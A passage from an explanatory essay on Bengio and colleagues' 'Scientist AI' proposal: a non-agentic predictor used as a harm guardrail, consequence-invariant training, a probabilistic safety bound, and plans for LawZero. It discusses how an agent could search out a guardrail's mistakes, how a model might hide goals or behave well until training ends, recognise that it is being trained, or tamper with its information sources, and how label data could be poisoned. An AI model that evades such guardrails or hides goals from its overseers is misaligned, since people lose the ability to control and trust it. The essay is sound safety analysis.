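where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) is the log-odds of an event with probability *p*, and *α* is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose *α* is 0.5. If releasing the answer raises the chance of harm from 1 to 2 per cent, the log-odds rise by 0.70 and the guardrail withholds it. If the chance rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the log-odds rise by only 0.04 and the answer goes out, although it adds the same one percentage point of risk. The rule also assumes that silence is the safe option, which would be wrong for a tornado warning.

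Where several forecasts are self-consistent, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit.

### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues rely on consequence-invariant training to keep goals out of the predictor. No part of the training may reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the predictor for the actual or expected effects of people using its answers.

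This rules out reinforcement learning from human approval, because an answer earns approval through its effect on the person who reads it. It also rules out rewarding a system for what its actions achieve in the world. Even rewarding forecasts that prove accurate after their release breaks the rule, since a system could earn the reward by making events easier to predict. Engineers also can't keep whichever of several versions customers like best, or reward a version for the effects a simulation predicts it would have.

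Some uses of reward remain possible. A component that decides which database to search could learn from whether its searches bring the predictor closer to the posterior. The predictor can also learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, as long as nobody selects it for causing them. Events after release can be added to the data for a later version, but only as ordinary records. If a forecast caused a bank run, those records would include the forecast, so the later version could learn that the forecast caused the run.

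The formal definition of consequence invariance uses symmetry. Swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" on all future coin tosses leaves the past unchanged, and it leaves all the probabilities unchanged because the coins are fair. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled version alike for every relabelling of this kind. Training that favoured predictors whose answers lead to heads would not be consequence-invariant, because it would treat the two versions differently.

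In the paper's example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 makes itself true. A predictor with a goal could steer the number to 5 by pushing it up from below and down from above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because if it pushes the number up from 3, it must push it down equally hard from −3, which is away from 5. But it could still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection that consequence invariance gives therefore depends on how many symmetries a situation has, and the paper doesn't analyse this for realistic cases.

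Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the formal condition is hard to check from a system's behaviour. They also leave open exactly how the condition relates to the plain-English rule.

### The safety bound

Training always stops short of the ideal posterior, so the predictor will make some errors. The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, limits the chance that these errors make it dangerous. The theorem uses the following terms:

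- A predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen limit, *A*, compared with a system that never answers. The posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison.
- A *loss band* is a group of predictors with nearly the same training loss, so they are about equally far from the posterior overall.
- *R* is the sparsity term. Before training, some fraction of the randomly initialised predictors in each band is dangerous, and *R* is the largest of these fractions.
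- *C* is the largest factor by which training ever multiplies the dangerous fraction of a band.

The theorem states that at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof is short. No band can have a dangerous fraction above *C* × *R*, so the fraction across all the bands can't be higher either. It is harder to show that the product is small, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can directly compute *C* or *R* in practice.

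The wider safety argument makes these assumptions:

1. The training objective has a single best solution, which is the posterior.
2. Questions about harm make up at least some minimum share of the training.
3. Dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band, because the harms in question require many coordinated errors.
4. Training doesn't greatly increase their share of a band. Consequence-invariance removes the most obvious reason why it would, but the features that training favours could still be more common in dangerous predictors by accident.
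5. Training never reaches a kind of predictor that random initialisation couldn't have produced.
6. The prior and the data are neutral, so nobody has chosen them in order to make the posterior's answers lead to harm.
7. The posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail.

The guardrail's limit on single answers doesn't guarantee the last assumption. Suppose 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.01, far below the threshold. If these effects add up, the log-odds rise by 10, enough to raise the chance of the harm from 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent. Designers would have to check separately that this can't happen. If the posterior were dangerous, many predictors close to it probably would be too, and better training would increase the danger.

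The paper also gives a simpler result for anyone who doubts that training leaves dangerous predictors rare. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior. The theorem extends the safety argument to every stage before that.

### Twenty errors or one

Much of the argument depends on whether dangerous errors have a common cause. Suppose a harm can happen only if the guardrail underestimates the risk on 20 particular questions, and each of these errors occurs in one predictor in ten. If the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 20 is (1/10)²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If a single feature causes all the errors, any predictor that makes one makes them all, so the fraction is 1/10.

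Even a rare shared feature makes a big difference. If one predictor in a million has it and the rest make their errors independently, about one in a million is dangerous, whether the danger requires 20 errors or 20,000.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They point out that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, we need some other reason to think that *R* is small.

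*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes a similar estimate for Go. If one move in 100 is good and winning takes 100 good moves, someone who plays at random will win once in 10²⁰⁰ games. But a good player makes all 100 moves using the same skill, and random changes to a program are unlikely to produce that skill unless something rewards winning. So much of the argument's support comes from consequence-invariance, and the exponent adds less than it seems to.

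The best argument for assuming that errors aren't shared is that training should easily correct a widely shared error. Suppose a feature makes the predictor report a 1 per cent chance of harm when the posterior gives 50 per cent. With a logarithmic penalty, this adds about 1.6 to the expected loss on each affected question. If the feature affects every question about harm, and these are 1 per cent of the training questions, the average loss rises by 0.016, which is a clear signal for training to correct the error. But if it affects only 20 equally weighted questions out of a billion, the average rises by about 0.00000003, and training will barely correct the error.

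Bengio and colleagues also expect the Explainer's statements to expose shared errors, because a false conclusion will tend to conflict with the probabilities of the statements meant to support it. They accept that the network might contain knowledge or plans it never expresses in words.

Their argument for accuracy is also a reason to expect shared errors. They want the predictor to answer new questions by reusing concepts and causal mechanisms that it learned elsewhere. If it learns one of these concepts slightly wrong, many of its answers will be wrong in the same direction. For example, a predictor that learned to treat anything written like medical advice as harmless could repeatedly misjudge the chatbot's messages. The experiments with insecure code suggest that a single change can affect a wide range of a network's answers, at least in models trained to imitate text.

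An appendix to the paper deals with this more directly. It replaces the bound for each loss band with

exp(*K* + *K*₀ + ln *N* − *dΨ*).

The term *dΨ* measures how rare dangerous predictors would be under a neutral way of sampling the band. The other terms weaken the bound. *N* is the number of patterns of error that could lead to the harm, *K*₀ accounts for bias in the random starting point, and *K* accounts for training accidentally favouring dangerous predictors. If *dΨ* is 100 and the other terms add up to 20, the bound is *e*⁻⁸⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. If *dΨ* falls to 25, the bound is *e*⁻⁵, or about 1 in 150.

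According to the appendix, *dΨ* can collapse if harmful errors lie along flat directions, along which predictors can vary a lot with little change in their loss. A shared feature that affects only a few rare questions could be one such direction.

Researchers could test the assumption that dangerous predictors are rare by searching for them within a narrow band. Finding many would refute the assumption, but a failed search wouldn't prove it. Measuring the starting fraction directly is also hard in the bands that matter most, because a randomly initialised network is almost never accurate.

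A theory that contains a hidden agent could also be a shared cause, as in Christiano's argument about Solomonoff induction. Bengio and colleagues reply that if such a theory dominated the posterior, people could discover it by asking the predictor to explain its data. They add that a theory about a malicious agent would also predict the harm the agent does, which should make the guardrail more cautious. This is convincing if the theory openly describes the agent's plans. But the reasoners in Christiano's argument control what their program predicts, so they could make it predict no harm.

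### What the argument leaves out

The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor, so someone could still use an honest predictor to design a weapon. It also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, if the data contain almost no information about a new virus, the posterior may underestimate the danger, and a predictor that matches it perfectly will make the same mistake. The paper also doesn't establish that agents that use the predictor are safe.

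Nobody has yet published a complete method for labelling the text, and the paper only lists what such a method must achieve. After Bengio's 2025 talk, an audience member worried that attackers could exploit the labels to poison the data. Bengio answered that designers would label something as a fact only if they knew it was true. The labels may help against some attacks, because an instruction hidden in a web page would be recorded as something someone wrote. But they don't protect against an attack on the labelling program itself.

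When another audience member asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that statements about things nobody observes could drift in meaning. For example, "X is true" might come to mean "experts would say X". The predictor's answers would then look sensible on most questions but describe what people say, which the labels are meant to prevent. He suggested testing for this by comparing how the predictor and an ordinary language model use such statements.

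### Feasibility and timing

In an interview for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Rob Wiblin pointed out to Bengio that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on building powerful agents and might dismiss the Scientist AI as a distraction. Bengio replied that companies would have a commercial reason to adopt a safe method if it produced equally capable systems. He didn't expect training costs to be very different, because the Scientist AI can use the same kinds of neural network as current models and changes only the training objective and the way the data are presented. He also thought that even a 1 per cent chance of disaster justified trying several approaches.

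Using the Scientist AI to check another company's agent would still be expensive. Wiblin estimated that training a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing cost. Bengio thought a guardrail might need less computing because it specialises in predicting harm, but he agreed that an agent could outwit a much less intelligent guardrail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so a cheaper, less capable one would be hard to justify. LawZero can't afford to train a system on that scale by itself.

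LawZero may fine-tune an existing language model to act as a guardrail so that it has something in use sooner. But the 2026 paper specifies that a true Scientist AI doesn't start from a pre-trained language model, since such models may already have learned to imitate human drives. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to an early, "scrappy" system, though he expected the system to be good enough for its first job. So the safety argument may not cover the first version people use.

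The 2026 paper is theoretical and doesn't report results from a trained Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the system at scale.

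Researchers at LawZero have also experimented on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, either by blanking out part of that activity or by adding random noise to it, then asked the model to identify the sentence. The models did this easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used blanking in training, so a model might be able to recognise that it is being trained. The result is relevant to the worry about a planner that behaves well until training ends, but it doesn't show whether the Scientist AI's own training would produce an honest predictor.

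### Turning the predictor into an agent

The 2025 proposal warned that someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. This is the same step as changing "report" to "execute" in Karnofsky's program. Bengio now plans to do this deliberately, because companies want agents. He told 80,000 Hours that an agent could ask the predictor how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to choose an action.

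An agent that searches hard enough will find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. An agent that considers 100,000 harmful actions will find about ten that get through, and if those actions serve its goal well, it will choose one of them. Bengio proposes training a single network both to choose actions and to predict harm. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and the training would stop the agent from exploiting cases where the guardrail's predictions are uncertain.

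He said that the same kind of mathematics gives such an agent an extremely small chance of achieving a difficult and harmful goal of its own. The 2026 paper doesn't include this result. According to the paper, training the predictor itself on feedback from its actions would bring back the pressure the plan is meant to exclude, so an agent's training would have to avoid this. The plan would also work badly if the predictor were confidently wrong, because the network would then have no sign of uncertainty to act on.

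Even a system that only helps scientists may need some agency. The 2025 proposal includes a component that suggests experiments according to how much they would reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct. Because it chooses experiments for their effect on what people will learn, it is an agent under Kenton and colleagues' causal test, though one with a narrow goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* discusses the danger that such a system might tamper with its sources of information, and proposes excluding experiments that would do so. Alternatively, scientists could devise the experiments themselves and ask the predictor for the likely result of each.

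### Who chooses the harms

The guardrail needs a definition of harm, which a predictor without preferences can't choose. Bengio and colleagues call this a normative decision that people should make. In his talk, Bengio said it should be a social choice, ideally a democratic one. People also have to decide how much risk to accept, since a threshold that suits a weather service might be reckless for a virus laboratory.

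This brings human values back in, but the guardrail needs much less than a complete account of them. It only needs a description of what to prevent, which the designers can write in ordinary language. Suppose the description is "serious damage to health", and a proposed answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing this on one reading of the phrase and a 50 per cent chance on another. If the predictor gives the readings probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, its overall estimate is about 10 per cent, which may be enough for the guardrail to withhold the answer even though nobody has settled what the phrase means.

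Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is enough, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. That is reasonable for a predictor with no goals, which doesn't search for gaps in the definition, but less reassuring when the guardrail checks an agent. If the definition leaves out the grandmother's music collection in Yudkowsky's burning house, an agent with a reason to destroy the collection can do so without the guardrail blocking it.

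The definition also determines which questions about harm the predictor must be trained on. It doesn't change which answers count as correct, because the target is the posterior under any definition.

The guarded system is an agent with a goal that people want it to have, like Bostrom's oracle that refuses to answer if it foresees a catastrophe. The predictor inside it has no such goal. If someone removed the guardrail, the predictor would still give the same probabilities, whether the user was a doctor or a poisoner.
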